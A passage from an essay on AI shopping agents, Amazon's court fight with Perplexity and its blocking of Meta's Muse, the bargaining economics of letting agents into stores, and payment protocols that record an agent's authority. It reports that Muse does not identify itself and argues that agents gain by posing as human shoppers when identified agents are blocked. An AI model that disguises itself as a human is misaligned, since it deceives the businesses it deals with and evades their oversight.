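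Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

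By 1 December, a federal judge had cut parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

### Who may design the store

Amazon's website works like a mechanism because Amazon decides what shoppers see, in what order, and what they can do next. An agent that reads every listing and ignores the advertisements changes that mechanism for its user. If Amazon can exclude agents, it can also set conditions for letting them in, such as showing users its sponsored products. Otherwise, the agent's maker decides how people shop there.

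Suppose shoppers would gain $120 in total from using an agent, while the store would lose $80 in advertising revenue. If the store has a right to exclude the agent, the agent's maker has to offer at least $80 for entry, which it could collect from its users. If the store has no such right, the maker pays nothing and the store bears the loss. Either way, the agent can enter and the net gain is $40. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the law in a case like this decides who gets the money but not whether the agent gets in.

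Bargaining is rarely that easy. The store doesn't know what the agent is worth to shoppers, so it might demand $150 and keep the agent out even though everyone could have gained from a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary negotiating procedure can avoid every such failure. Who holds the legal right can therefore affect whether agents get in, as well as who profits.

A store may also have reasons to exclude an agent that would be worth admitting. Amazon launched its own shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024, so other companies' agents compete with it. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That argument is fair for a small restaurant but weaker for a store so large that many sellers and shoppers can't easily avoid it.

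Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has an incentive problem. If a store blocks every agent that identifies itself, an agent does better by posing as a human shopper. Agents have good reason to identify themselves only if stores promise not to block them merely for being agents, or if the penalty for disguise is large enough. Neither the August ruling nor Amazon's own rules contain such a promise. The ruling freed Perplexity from a ban, but it didn't order Amazon to let agents in.

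### Legal duties written into software

Defenders of mechanism design can reply that a protocol, a shared set of technical rules for how agents communicate, could settle many of these disputes in advance. Google published one example, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A shopper digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. The seller signs a record of the items and their total price, and the payment record shows that an agent was involved. If the agent spends $260, everyone can see that it exceeded its authority.

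Software can also carry out the steps of a dispute. A marketplace could hold a payment for three days, let either side object, and send any objection to an arbitrator whose decision releases the money. This would have been better than Quoine's procedure, in which the exchange judged its own case after the trades had gone through.

Osmond (2026) makes a broader case for this approach in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, arguing that a public governance graph like the one Pierucci and colleagues proposed would create a clear record for deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. A good record would help a court, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for a loss that the graph's designers didn't foresee. Osmond acknowledges gaps in decentralised finance, where financial services run as programs on a blockchain and institutions have less power to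 oversee them.

Quoine's case shows both the value and the limits of such rules. The exchange could have made every user accept the clause about aberrant prices, and its software could have rejected any trade more than 20% away from the price elsewhere. But the failure began when Quoine's program lost its connection to the prices elsewhere. A check that used the same connection would have failed too, unless somebody had programmed it to stop all trading when prices were missing, which is an easy rule to write now that the problem is known.

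Other legal questions are hard to write as rules. A signed limit of $200 doesn't settle whether seats behind a pillar were what the shopper wanted. The judges in Singapore had to decide whether a programmer had acted honestly and whether returning the bitcoins would cause too much hardship. A protocol can send such questions to an arbitrator, but the arbitrator still has to use the same kind of judgement. Companies also can't always keep a dispute out of court, because private agreements can't override every consumer protection or criminal law.

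A protocol's designers also can't know how courts will later interpret the law. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) records that at a hearing in June 2026, one of the appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying the Act to AI agents. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about Perplexity's access within five months. A developer who had programmed an agent to follow the March ruling would have kept it out of Amazon's store. By August, keeping it out was stricter than the appeals court thought the Act required, and the contract claims that might justify doing so again had not yet been filed.
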